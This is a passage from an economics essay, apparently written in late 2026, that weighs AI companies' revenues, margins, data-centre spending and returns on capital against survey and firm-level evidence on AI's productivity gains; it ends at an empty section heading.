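Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, thinks open-weight models are less of a threat to the leading AI companies than they look. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that the companies' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given quality. GPT-5.6 Luna is an example. Lower running costs help OpenAI keep customers who would otherwise switch to an open-weight model, but it may earn little from those customers if it has to match a very low price.

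### Why revenue can rise while prices fall

A company that reads incoming contracts with an AI agent might use 5 million tokens on each one. At $2 per million tokens, each check costs $10, so the company won't check small contracts if doing so is worth only $7. If the price falls to $1 per million, a check costs $5 and the company starts checking small contracts too. It may then use several times as many tokens at half the price.

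In the table, a model maker starts by selling 1 quadrillion tokens a month at $2 per million, and then halves its price.

| | Tokens a month | Revenue | Running cost per million tokens | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 1 quadrillion | $2 billion | $1.00 | $1 billion |
| Use triples, running cost unchanged | 3 quadrillion | $3 billion | $1.00 | Nothing |
| Use triples, running cost halves | 3 quadrillion | $3 billion | $0.50 | $1.5 billion |
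| Use doubles, running cost halves | 2 quadrillion | $2 billion | $0.50 | $1 billion |

Revenue grows whenever use more than doubles, but in the second row the company has 50% more revenue and no money left to train its next model.

Investors often answer worries about falling prices with the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Token use has grown very quickly. But Phillips reports that in Ramp's data, businesses' spending on tokens was flat in August and September while their use kept rising, so the extra use only just made up for lower prices. The data cover only two months and only Ramp's customers.

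### Anthropic's accounts

The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, is the best evidence against Marcus's view of profits. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of the year to $11.6 billion in the second, and that the company made its first operating profit. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts second-quarter compute costs at $5.6 billion, or 48 cents for each dollar of revenue. Two quarters earlier, Anthropic spent more than $1.40 on compute for each dollar of revenue.

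The prospectus also shows a half-year loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest any company has ever recorded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, explains that $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and can swap the loan for 1% of its shares, when the company is worth $10 billion. If the company's value rises to $50 billion, that 1% is worth $500 million, and the company records the $400 million increase in what it owes as a loss.

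The charge takes no cash out of the company. The cost falls on the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller share of a more valuable business. Anthropic recorded the charge because investors had come to think the company was worth far more, so the loss isn't evidence that it sells its models for less than they cost. Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash.

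The next table uses Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, together about $2.3 billion in the first half. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures, which first appeared in press reports. The profits in the last column are the margin multiplied by revenue.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Adjusted operating margin | Adjusted operating profit |
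|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | – | −13% | −$0.6 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 147% | 19% | $2.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion | 45% | 11% | $1.8 billion |

Anthropic's third quarter was profitable, at least on the adjusted measure, so the profitable quarter that Marcus dismissed as unusual was not the only one. If pay in shares and gifts continued at the first-half rate, Anthropic would still have made a small profit in the third quarter after subtracting them.

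The third-quarter results also give Marcus some support. Revenue rose by $5.2 billion but adjusted profit fell by about $0.4 billion, so costs rose by more than revenue. Price cuts, training larger models, or renting computers before customers needed them could each explain this, and the published figures don't show which mattered most. An 11% margin is low for a software company, but not for one growing 45% in a quarter.

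### A moat or a run of good models

OpenAI had a better third quarter than Anthropic by one measure, with revenue growing about 50%, helped by the popularity of GPT-6, released in September. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business report, OpenAI had expected its annualized revenue (sales from a recent period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year) to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

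*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. Insiders partly blamed GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released that month. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of customers' API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage.

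OpenAI also has much worse margins. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion on revenue of roughly $10 billion in its latest quarter. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing fast, though advertising is still only about 6% of its revenue. All of OpenAI's figures come from leaks or its own statements, and it doesn't disclose how it calculates them.

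OpenAI's trouble supports Marcus's argument that it doesn't have much of a moat, since customers evidently don't stay out of loyalty. But it weakens his argument that models are becoming interchangeable. If they were interchangeable, a disappointing release would hardly matter, because nobody would notice the difference. Marcus compares AI companies to airlines, whose passengers may choose by fare, but these customers turned down a new model because they didn't like working with it. In this respect AI companies are more like film studios, which have no moat around their next film even though people don't choose films by ticket price.

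A company in such a business can do well as long as its products keep succeeding, but it has a moat only if customers stay when its products are worse than its rivals'. Anthropic faced something like that situation in the third quarter. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and he mentions a possible seasonal dip. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45%.

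But this growth is weak evidence that customers stayed, because the whole market was expanding and a quarterly total can rise after monthly sales have levelled off. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic took in $3.0 billion in April, $3.9 billion in May and $4.7 billion in June, its second-quarter total would be $11.6 billion. If it then took in $5.6 billion in each of the next three months, its third-quarter total would be $16.8 billion. That matches Anthropic's 45% growth, even though monthly sales don't grow after July. Flat sales after July would also fit Ramp's data.

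Investors who think an AI company can keep a lasting advantage over its rivals point to Claude Code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that it has 54% of the corporate market for AI coding. Its analysts expect a model's lead on benchmarks to halve within six to twelve months, but they think customers have built Claude Code so deeply into the systems that test and release their software that a better rival model wouldn't make them switch. A bank that has spent months getting a coding tool through its security checks also has little reason to replace it for a small benchmark gain.

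Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, sees much less loyalty. He told Phillips that businesses can move billions of dollars in spending from one provider to another when a new model comes out. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with it for users. Customers who buy through these marketplaces already have an account with a company that sells other models.

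Both views could be right about different customers. Switching is easy for a company whose own software sends requests to a model through an API, because its programmers may only have to change a few lines and repeat their tests. Switching is harder for a company whose staff work in Claude Code all day. Anthropic's largest customers haven't had much time to show which kind they are. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses now bring it more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025, so at least 92% of them have been spending that much for about a year or less.

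As of December 2026, there is good evidence of leads that last for weeks or months, but little evidence that any company has a lasting advantage over its competitors. Anthropic's profits show that a company can earn money from such a lead, but it is uncertain for how long. Williams suggests that demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation. Anthropic has promised to spend so much on compute that it could struggle if its growth stopped, even if the business were profitable.

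### Selling models and renting capacity

Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, but the hyperscalers are spending the $700 billion, and model makers have to pay them rent whether or not they make a profit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and that close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than its entire revenue and had to cover the shortfall with money from other sources.

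Anthropic also rents most of its machines. Tully reports that it spent $482 million on capital expenditure in the first half of 2026, less than a tenth of its compute costs in the second quarter alone. If a price war cuts Anthropic's income, its own margins shrink first.

A price war could help the hyperscalers. In the second row of the table of price cuts, the model maker has nothing left after running costs, but it needs three times as many machines, so it pays the hyperscalers three times as much rent. In the third row, each machine does twice as much work, so the model maker needs one and a half times as many. It would need fewer machines only if use grew more slowly than efficiency. For example, if use stayed the same and each machine did twice as much work, half of the machines would be idle.

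This helps explain why Amazon decided to give Ergo away. A company that rents out computers benefits when the software that runs on them is cheap. Amazon charges customers who use Ergo on AWS, and it doesn't have to share those customers with Anthropic or OpenAI.

Alphabet and Microsoft both lose and gain when AI models get cheaper. For example, cheaper models reduce what Alphabet can charge for Gemini but increase demand for Google Cloud. Meta has no cloud customers, so it is the least protected from falling model prices.

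Renting out computing capacity could also become a commodity business. 龙 reports that Chanos, on the podcast with Marcus, described AI data centres as equipment leasing, in which the owner buys chips from Nvidia and rents them out. A competitor can buy the same chips. Open-weight models also make it easier to switch providers, because a customer can run the same model on another company's machines. The customer's data may still keep it from switching, as Jassy argues.

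A commodity business can be profitable. Copper from one mine is much like copper from another, but mining companies make a lot of money when copper is scarce. Computing capacity is scarce in late 2026, so the hyperscalers can charge good rents for machines that their competitors also own. They lose that pricing power if they all build enough to end the shortage.

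## Whether the data centres earn back their cost

Companies that rent out computing capacity have benefited from the shortage of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion from their cloud businesses, $39 billion more than a year earlier. Marcus's claim in April that the four hyperscalers were making no major profits on AI is hard to check directly, because none of them publishes a profit for AI alone. But they publish how fast their cloud businesses are growing and how much they spend on building, and two of them also publish the profits of those businesses.

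### What the cloud businesses earn

The table shows results for July–September 2026. The backlog figures for AWS come from 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*; those for Microsoft come from its *FY27 Q1* earnings release; and those for Alphabet come from a Chinese transcript of its earnings call, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Operating profit is revenue minus running costs and depreciation, before tax, interest and gains or losses on investments.

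| | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating profit | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion | $578 billion |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | Not published | $677 billion, with other Microsoft products |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | $561 billion |

Microsoft has only now disclosed Azure's revenue for a single quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) reports an operating profit of $40.6 billion for the division that contains Azure, but that division also sells Microsoft 365, the company's office software, so the figure reveals little about the profit from AI.

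The other two clouds are more informative. AWS's operating profit rose by $6.4 billion in a year on about $13 billion of extra revenue. Google Cloud's rose by $7.5 billion on $15.5 billion of extra revenue (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Both businesses therefore kept nearly half of the extra revenue as operating profit. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, named AI infrastructure and services as the main reason for Google Cloud's growth. Google Cloud's profit margin widened from 23.7% to 36.2%, whereas it should have shrunk if that work lost money.

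On this evidence, Marcus's claim is wrong for Alphabet and probably for Amazon, at least if it means that supplying AI to customers earns little. It was already doubtful for Alphabet when he made it, because Google Cloud's operating profit had tripled to $6.6 billion in the first quarter.

Google Cloud's profit looks better than its data centres alone would justify. Some of it comes from selling TPU systems, which use Google's own AI chips, for customers to install in their own data centres. Alphabet called these sales a meaningful contributor to revenue growth, but they don't show what a data centre can earn in rent. Alphabet also keeps some AI costs outside the cloud division. The part of the company that pays for shared AI research made an operating loss of $5.4 billion in the first quarter, according to Value the Markets' *Alphabet (NASDAQ: GOOGL) Posts 63% Cloud Growth* (2026).

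Alphabet's depreciation is also about to rise. The company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, when its depreciation charge was $8.4 billion. If 65% of that spending went on equipment that lasts six years and the rest on buildings that last 20, it will add about $1.6 billion to the charge in every later quarter. A full year of spending at that rate would add $6.5 billion a quarter, more than half of Google Cloud's present operating profit. Search and YouTube would bear part of the increase, but Google Cloud still has to keep growing to maintain its present profit.

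The backlog of cloud contracts suggests that the data centres will earn back their cost. Alphabet expects to turn slightly more than 55% of its $561 billion backlog into revenue within two years, or about $154 billion a year. Google Cloud's revenue is $123 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so if customers honour their contracts, revenue will exceed its present level even without new customers. However, *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a blog post that collects warnings about the boom, reports that by July OpenAI and Anthropic owed about half of the backlog at the largest cloud companies.

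The three backlogs total $1.8 trillion, about two and a half times the four companies' planned spending for 2026. This comparison makes the spending look easier to recover than it is, because a backlog is future revenue, not profit. Revenue from a contract for computing in 2028 also has to cover the cost of electricity and of servers that the cloud company hasn't bought yet.

### Gains that exist only on paper

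Alphabet's net income, the profit left for shareholders, rose 81% to $62.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Capital Brief's *Alphabet shares surge as Google Cloud delivers record revenue growth*. The rise had little to do with renting out computers. Alphabet's operating profit was $39.7 billion, which would have left about $32 billion after tax at 20%, so roughly half of the net income came from outside the company's operations.

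Most of the difference came from shares that Alphabet owns in other companies. Suppose a company buys 10% of an AI start-up for $2 billion, and new investors later value the start-up at $60 billion. The stake is now worth $6 billion, and accounting rules can require the owner to report a $4 billion gain, although it has sold nothing and received no cash. *Portents Of Doom* cites Baolian Wang's calculation that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of non-operating gains in the first quarter, which raised the earnings of the S&P 500 by about 12%.

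These gains can reverse. In the third quarter Alphabet's net income fell from $35.0 billion to $26.5 billion while its operating profit rose 30%. It had recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings, compared with a $10.9 billion gain a year earlier. An analyst quoted in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) blamed Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and called the loss "accounting noise", a description that applies equally to the gains in the first quarter.

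The other companies' accounts show the same effect. Amazon's net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion in the third quarter, even though its operating profit rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion. The year before, its net income had included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its investment in Anthropic. Microsoft's net income rose 32%, or 18% without the effect of its stake in OpenAI.

Operating profit is the better measure of whether the data centres are earning back their cost, because it excludes gains on stakes in AI companies. Those stakes can be good investments, and their owners may eventually sell them for cash, but they are separate from the data centres. Their value also depends on what other investors will pay for AI shares, which is partly what Marcus disputes.

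### Why the cash is disappearing

By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year. Their combined free cash flow over the twelve months to September was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. Of the four, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

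Amazon's free cash flow over the twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash, up 29%, but its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion to about $211 billion. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that investors were worried about how fast Amazon was using up cash, and that its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading.

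Alphabet's cash from operations also fell in the third quarter, by 13% from a year earlier, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) traces most of the fall in operating cash to items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion, and the company told analysts that it had signed contracts for all the TPU inventory. It also paid a $5.2 billion fine to the European Commission. Over the first nine months of 2026, cash from operations was still 13% higher than a year earlier.

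Negative free cash flow doesn't show that an investment is losing money, because a company that builds quickly pays for new servers long before they earn back their cost. Suppose a company doubles its spending on servers every year, and each server starts earning the year after the company buys it and lasts five years. If every $100 of servers brings in $30 a year after running costs, the company earns a return of about 15% a year. If they bring in $18 a year, the company gets back only $90 of every $100 it spent over the five years.

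| Year | Spent on servers | Free cash flow, good case | Free cash flow, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| 2 | $200 | −$170 | −$182 |
| 3 | $400 | −$310 | −$346 |
| 4 | $800 | −$590 | −$674 |

In the good case, free cash flow gets worse each year even though every server is an excellent purchase. The bad case looks almost the same until spending stops growing. If the company then keeps spending $800 a year, free cash flow turns positive in year 7 in the good case but never does in the bad one.

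The hyperscalers haven't reached that point. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) cites average forecasts that put the four companies' capital spending at nearly $950 billion in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely. The companies' free cash flow will probably stay low or get worse in 2027 whether or not the data centres are a good investment. It would be a clearer sign of trouble if cash from operations stopped growing for several quarters while new capacity kept opening.

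### What $700 billion of assets has to earn

To recover the cost of the data centres, the companies have to earn enough each year to cover the assets' loss in value and a return to investors on the money still tied up in them. Suppose the companies buy $700 billion of assets, 65% of it servers and networking equipment and 35% buildings, which is Alphabet's split for the third quarter. The other companies' splits may differ. Suppose also that the equipment lasts six years, the buildings last 20 and the cost of capital is 9% a year.

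The equipment costs $455 billion and loses $76 billion of value a year. The buildings cost $245 billion and lose $12 billion a year. Adding a 9% return on the total of $700 billion, which is $63 billion, brings the charge for the first year to about $151 billion. If the equipment lasts only three years, as some critics expect, it loses $152 billion a year and the charge rises to about $227 billion.

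| First year, in billions | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of equipment | $76 | $152 |
| Depreciation of buildings | $12 | $12 |
| 9% return on $700 billion | $63 | $63 |
| Total before running costs | $151 | $227 |
| Revenue needed if running costs take 40% of it | $252 | $378 |

The charge is highest in the first year, because investors have less money tied up in the assets later. If the equipment lasts six years, the charge falls to $143 billion in the second year and $111 billion in the sixth. Spread evenly over each asset's life, like mortgage payments, it comes to about $128 billion a year for as long as the equipment lasts. Revenue must also cover electricity, staff and other running costs. The last row of the table leaves out tax and assumes that running costs take 40% of revenue, which is only a guess.

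The companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, and most of what they bought should now be in use, so that year's spending allows a first test. On the same assumptions, it requires about $148 billion a year of extra revenue if the equipment lasts six years, or $221 billion if it lasts three. The three clouds' annualized revenue rose by $157 billion between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The 2025 investment therefore appears to be paying for itself if the equipment lasts six years, but falling well short if it lasts three.

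This is a rough test. The $410 billion includes Meta's data centres, Amazon's warehouses and the servers behind Google Search, none of which exist to earn cloud revenue. Some of it also went on replacing old servers, which keeps revenue from falling but doesn't add to it. Including this spending makes the test too strict. However, some of the cloud businesses' growth came from ordinary computing unrelated to AI, from machines bought in 2026 and from TPU sales, which makes the test too lenient.

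The $700 billion of spending in 2026 requires a larger increase in yearly revenue, $252 billion. If each of the three clouds grew for another year at its present rate, together they would add about $260 billion. But nearly half of that depends on Google Cloud doubling again. If it grew by 50% instead, the combined increase would be just under $200 billion. Leaving Meta out of the companies' latest plans would lower the requirement to about $210 billion, so the result would still be close.

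Jassy expects Amazon to meet this standard. He told investors that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and could reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. Growth of 40% a year would raise its annual revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion in two years. Much of that revenue is already under contract, but to earn it Amazon will have to spend what Jassy calls "meaningfully more" in 2027.

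At their latest rates, the model makers Anthropic and OpenAI take in about $67 billion and $50 billion a year. Together that is less than half of the $252 billion needed to pay for one year of building. Total AI revenue is larger, because the hyperscalers sell their own AI services and other companies run open-weight models on rented machines, but no reliable figure exists for it. Adding the model makers' sales to the hyperscalers' would also count some money twice, since model makers pay much of their revenue to the hyperscalers as rent.

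*Portents Of Doom* gives two widely differing estimates of the revenue that AI needs. J.P. Morgan expected $5 trillion of investment over five years and thought AI would need revenue of $650 billion a year to justify it, while the consultancy Bain estimated $2 trillion. If spending is split as Alphabet's is and equipment lasts six years, depreciation on $5 trillion of assets would be about $630 billion a year. Revenue of $650 billion would leave almost nothing for electricity or investors, so J.P. Morgan probably assumed that the assets would last much longer. If the companies bought the $5 trillion of assets evenly over five years, the method used here gives a required revenue of about $1.6 trillion a year by the end of that period, which is closer to Bain's figure.

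### Chanos on the return from new investment

Return on invested capital is a year's operating profit after tax, divided by the capital put into the business. A company's overall figure combines new data centres with older businesses such as Google Search, which earn large profits on little capital, so it can be high even while the newest projects lose money. To judge the new projects, an investor can divide the increase in yearly profit by the capital added to produce it.

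Jim Chanos, a short seller who discussed the boom with Marcus on a podcast, argues that the return on new investment peaked in 2024 and may fall below the cost of capital by mid-2027. This could happen even while profits rise. If a company adds $100 billion of capital and its yearly after-tax profit rises by $6 billion, it earns only 6% on money for which investors require 9%. Chanos has a financial interest in being right, since short sellers make money when share prices fall.

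The third-quarter results allow a rough estimate of the return for two of the companies. Google Cloud's operating profit grew by $30 billion at a yearly rate, or about $24 billion after tax at 20%. Alphabet spent $160 billion on property and equipment over the same twelve months, so the return is 15%, even with spending on Search and YouTube included. AWS's profit grew by about $20 billion after tax. That is just under 10% of the $211 billion Amazon spent across all its businesses, or about 15% of the amount spent on AWS if its share was two thirds, as Fitzgerald's dollar figures for the third quarter suggest.

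All of these estimates are above 9%, so Chanos's forecast hasn't come true early. But they probably overstate the return on AI itself, because both cloud businesses would have earned some of the extra profit without AI, and much of the year's spending hasn't yet been counted as depreciation. The estimates also depend on the companies' assumption that most of their equipment lasts about six years. If it lasts three, their reported profits are too high, and so are the estimates.

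The usual reply to Chanos is that assets under construction count as capital from the day the company pays for them but earn nothing until they are in use. Suppose a company spent $100 billion last year and $200 billion this year, and half a year's spending is always tied up in unfinished buildings and servers waiting for installation. Its idle assets grow from $50 billion to $100 billion, so its working capacity grows by only $150 billion. If that extra capacity earns 12%, profit rises by $18 billion, and the return on the $200 billion looks like 9%. If spending then stays at $200 billion, the idle assets stop growing and the measured return rises to the true 12%.

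This reply has some merit while Alphabet is doubling its capital spending every year, but it can't explain a very low return. Jassy says Amazon buys most servers only a few months before they go into use, and equipment accounts for about two thirds of Alphabet's infrastructure spending. Most of the money that sits idle for long is therefore in buildings. In the example, the delay lowers the return from 12% to 9%, which is too small a drop to explain a return of 3%.

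New assets also look worse than old ones because the return is calculated as the year's profit divided by the asset's remaining value in the accounts. The server in the earlier example makes a profit of $12,000 every year, while its value in the accounts falls by $60,000 a year. Its return is therefore 4% in the first year and 20% in the fifth, when its remaining value is $60,000. Its true return, based on the cash from all five years, is about 6.4% a year. This calculation understates the returns of a company whose servers are mostly new, and overstates them once the company stops buying and its servers age.

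Alphabet told analysts in October that it expected the return on invested capital over the whole investment cycle to be well above its cost of capital, and Amazon also expects a strong return. Neither company said when the cycle would end or gave a figure for the return, so their forecasts are as hard to test as Marcus's undated prediction of a collapse.

Chanos's forecast has a date, so it can be tested. Gerut puts Alphabet's expected capital spending for 2027 at $300 billion. To earn 9% after tax on that sum, Alphabet would have to add about $34 billion to its yearly operating profit, or $8.4 billion a quarter. Google Cloud added $7.5 billion a quarter in the year to September 2026, when its revenue grew faster than ever before. Alphabet would therefore need a larger increase from Cloud, or part of the return from Search and its other businesses. That is possible, but it would be difficult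 in a price war.

### Meta

Marcus's claim about profits fits Meta better than it fits the other three companies. Meta has no large cloud business, so it has no profit or backlog figures comparable to Google Cloud's to report. Its third-quarter revenue was $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, and its capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Capital expenditure was 54% of revenue at Meta, compared with 40% at Alphabet. Meta's free cash flow fell from $12.4 billion in the first quarter to below zero in the third.

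AI can still pay for itself at Meta by improving the company's existing products. If a better model chooses posts that keep people on Instagram longer, Meta can show them more advertisements. If it also predicts more accurately which people will buy a product, advertisers will pay more for each advertisement. This income appears in the accounts as ordinary advertising revenue, so outsiders can't tell how much of it Meta would have earned with older and cheaper systems.

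Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion in 2026. A rough calculation, using the same split, asset lives and running costs as for the $700 billion, suggests that $140 billion of assets would have to bring in about $50 billion of extra revenue in the first year. Meta's revenue grew by about $53 billion at a yearly rate in the year to September. If AI caused all of that growth, similar growth the following year would cover the cost. If advertising would have grown by 13% anyway, AI caused only half of the growth, and Meta would be $23 billion short. If the equipment lasted three years, Meta would need $76 billion, more than all of its growth.

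Meta says its AI investments will take longer to produce returns than its established business does. It expects its AI system, Muse, to become ten times as efficient within a year. It thinks further rapid gains over the following few years are "highly likely" and would make Muse highly profitable. The chips Meta is buying in 2026 will be several years old by then.

If the plan fails, Meta has fewer ways to recover its money than the others. When a customer leaves, Amazon can rent the same server to another. Meta could rent out its spare machines too, but it would have to find customers and compete with three much larger cloud businesses, which would probably also have spare capacity. For now Meta is a customer in that market, and Amazon lists it among the companies that signed new agreements with AWS in the third quarter.

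## Whether the technology works well enough for its buyers

Customers will keep renting the data centres only if AI is worth more to them than it costs. Marcus said in April that few of them were seeing major returns, and he partly blames the technology, because he thinks LLMs remain unreliable however large they become. But even a reliable tool may earn little for a company that hasn't reorganized its work around it. Companies can also profit from unreliable tools where mistakes are easy to catch.

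### The MIT report of 2025

The best-known figure on returns comes from a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, which concluded that 95% of organizations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. The group examined over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders, according to PPC Land.

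That figure is less precise than it sounds. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a sentence that applies the percentages to pilots, or trial projects, not organizations. About 5% of pilots were producing millions of dollars in value, while the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. But a trial can be useful without a measurable effect. If 20 employees each save two hours a week and their time is worth $50 an hour, the company saves about $100,000 a year. Nobody could find that in the accounts of a company with $1 billion in revenue, especially if the employees spend the time on other work.

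BigDATAwire points out that the report barely explains how it arrived at 95%, and that it counts any pilot without a sustained gain in profit as a failure, whatever else the pilot achieved. The newsletter AI Realist adds that the researchers were promoting their own technical standard for AI agents, and that the report's framing supports that standard. The pilots also used models that are now well over a year old.

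The report's explanation for the failures, that the tools didn't remember feedback or adapt to the way a company works, has held up better than its headline number. This weakness has only recently begun to shrink. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models as the first to improve substantially over ten attempts at a board game.

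### What executives report

Later surveys have larger samples and clearer questions. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. A larger round followed in summer 2026.

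Around the time of the first round, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives in the United States for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). The average gains in the table are from their *AI Survey Appendix*.

| Survey | Executives | Reported effect on productivity | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, first round | Nearly 6,000 in four countries | None at nine firms in ten | 1.4% over three years |
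| United States | Nearly 750 | 1.8% in 2025, on average | 3.0% in 2026 |
| International, summer 2026 | Nearly 9,000 in seven countries | 0.2% a year over three years | 0.6% a year over the next three |

The first two results may be compatible. If a tenth of firms gained 18% and the rest gained nothing, nine in ten executives would report no effect and the average gain would still be 1.8%. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July that perhaps 10% of companies had worked out how to use AI and become markedly more productive. He said most hadn't yet applied it on any scale, and some had become less productive for now because they had hired people to work out what to do with it.

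Executives may also overestimate AI's benefits. In August, Baslandze and colleagues reported in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) that measured gains lagged behind those executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, not from lower costs.

Light use alone could explain small effects. In the first international round, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If it saved them a third of that time, they would gain half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week. By the summer, their average use had risen to 2.1 hours a week.

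The summer round also suggests that American firms are spending more on AI than they have gained from it so far. They expected to spend about $2,000 per employee in 2026. A gain of 0.2% a year for three years comes to 0.6%, which is worth roughly $1,200 per worker a year, since American workers produce about $200,000 each. This comparison is crude, because the 0.2% is an average across seven countries and 2% of firms account for over half of the spending. If the executives' forecast for the next three years is right, the yearly gain will grow to about $4,800 per worker, more than twice what firms now spend.

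### Evidence from business records

Sales, bank and wage records don't depend on what executives believe. The most striking result comes from a large Chinese e-commerce platform, which added generative AI to its sellers' business software in 2024. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares sellers who used the AI with similar sellers who didn't, before and after adoption. If users' monthly sales rose from $1,000 to $1,700 while the others' rose from $1,000 to $1,120, the estimated effect of AI would be the difference between $1,700 and $1,120, or about 52%.

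The actual estimate was 51.6%, for sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Nearly all of the increase came from more orders, and the smallest sellers gained the most in proportion. Sellers who adopt AI may be more ambitious than those who don't, which would exaggerate its effect, but a second statistical method designed to correct for this confirmed the result. The markets themselves also grew, so the adopters did not simply take customers from their competitors. But the study measures sales, not profit. The platform also supplied a ready-made tool that drew on data from all its sellers, which few businesses elsewhere could get.

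Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports JPMorganChase Institute data on 124,000 small businesses. The $47,000 gain was in the first year, and firms at least eight years old gained nothing. Young firms that are already growing may be more willing to try AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) combined an official Danish survey of firms' technology with monthly wage records. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind its earlier trend than employment at other firms had. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less, particularly in occupations exposed to AI. If those firms had produced as much as they would have with the staff they didn't hire, their output per worker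 would be about 12% higher. But the study doesn't measure productivity, so the adopters may just have grown more slowly.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the business association Eurochambres, finds that AI adoption and labour productivity rise together in Europe. The link is strongest for image recognition and process automation, neither of which requires an LLM. Higher productivity may also lead firms to adopt AI, since Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms use AI more.

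The Chinese, American and Danish records all cover small firms or find their main effects in them. This matters to the hyperscalers because the 2% of firms that do over half of the spending are presumably large, and nobody has yet published comparable records of what those firms get for their money.

### American output and productivity

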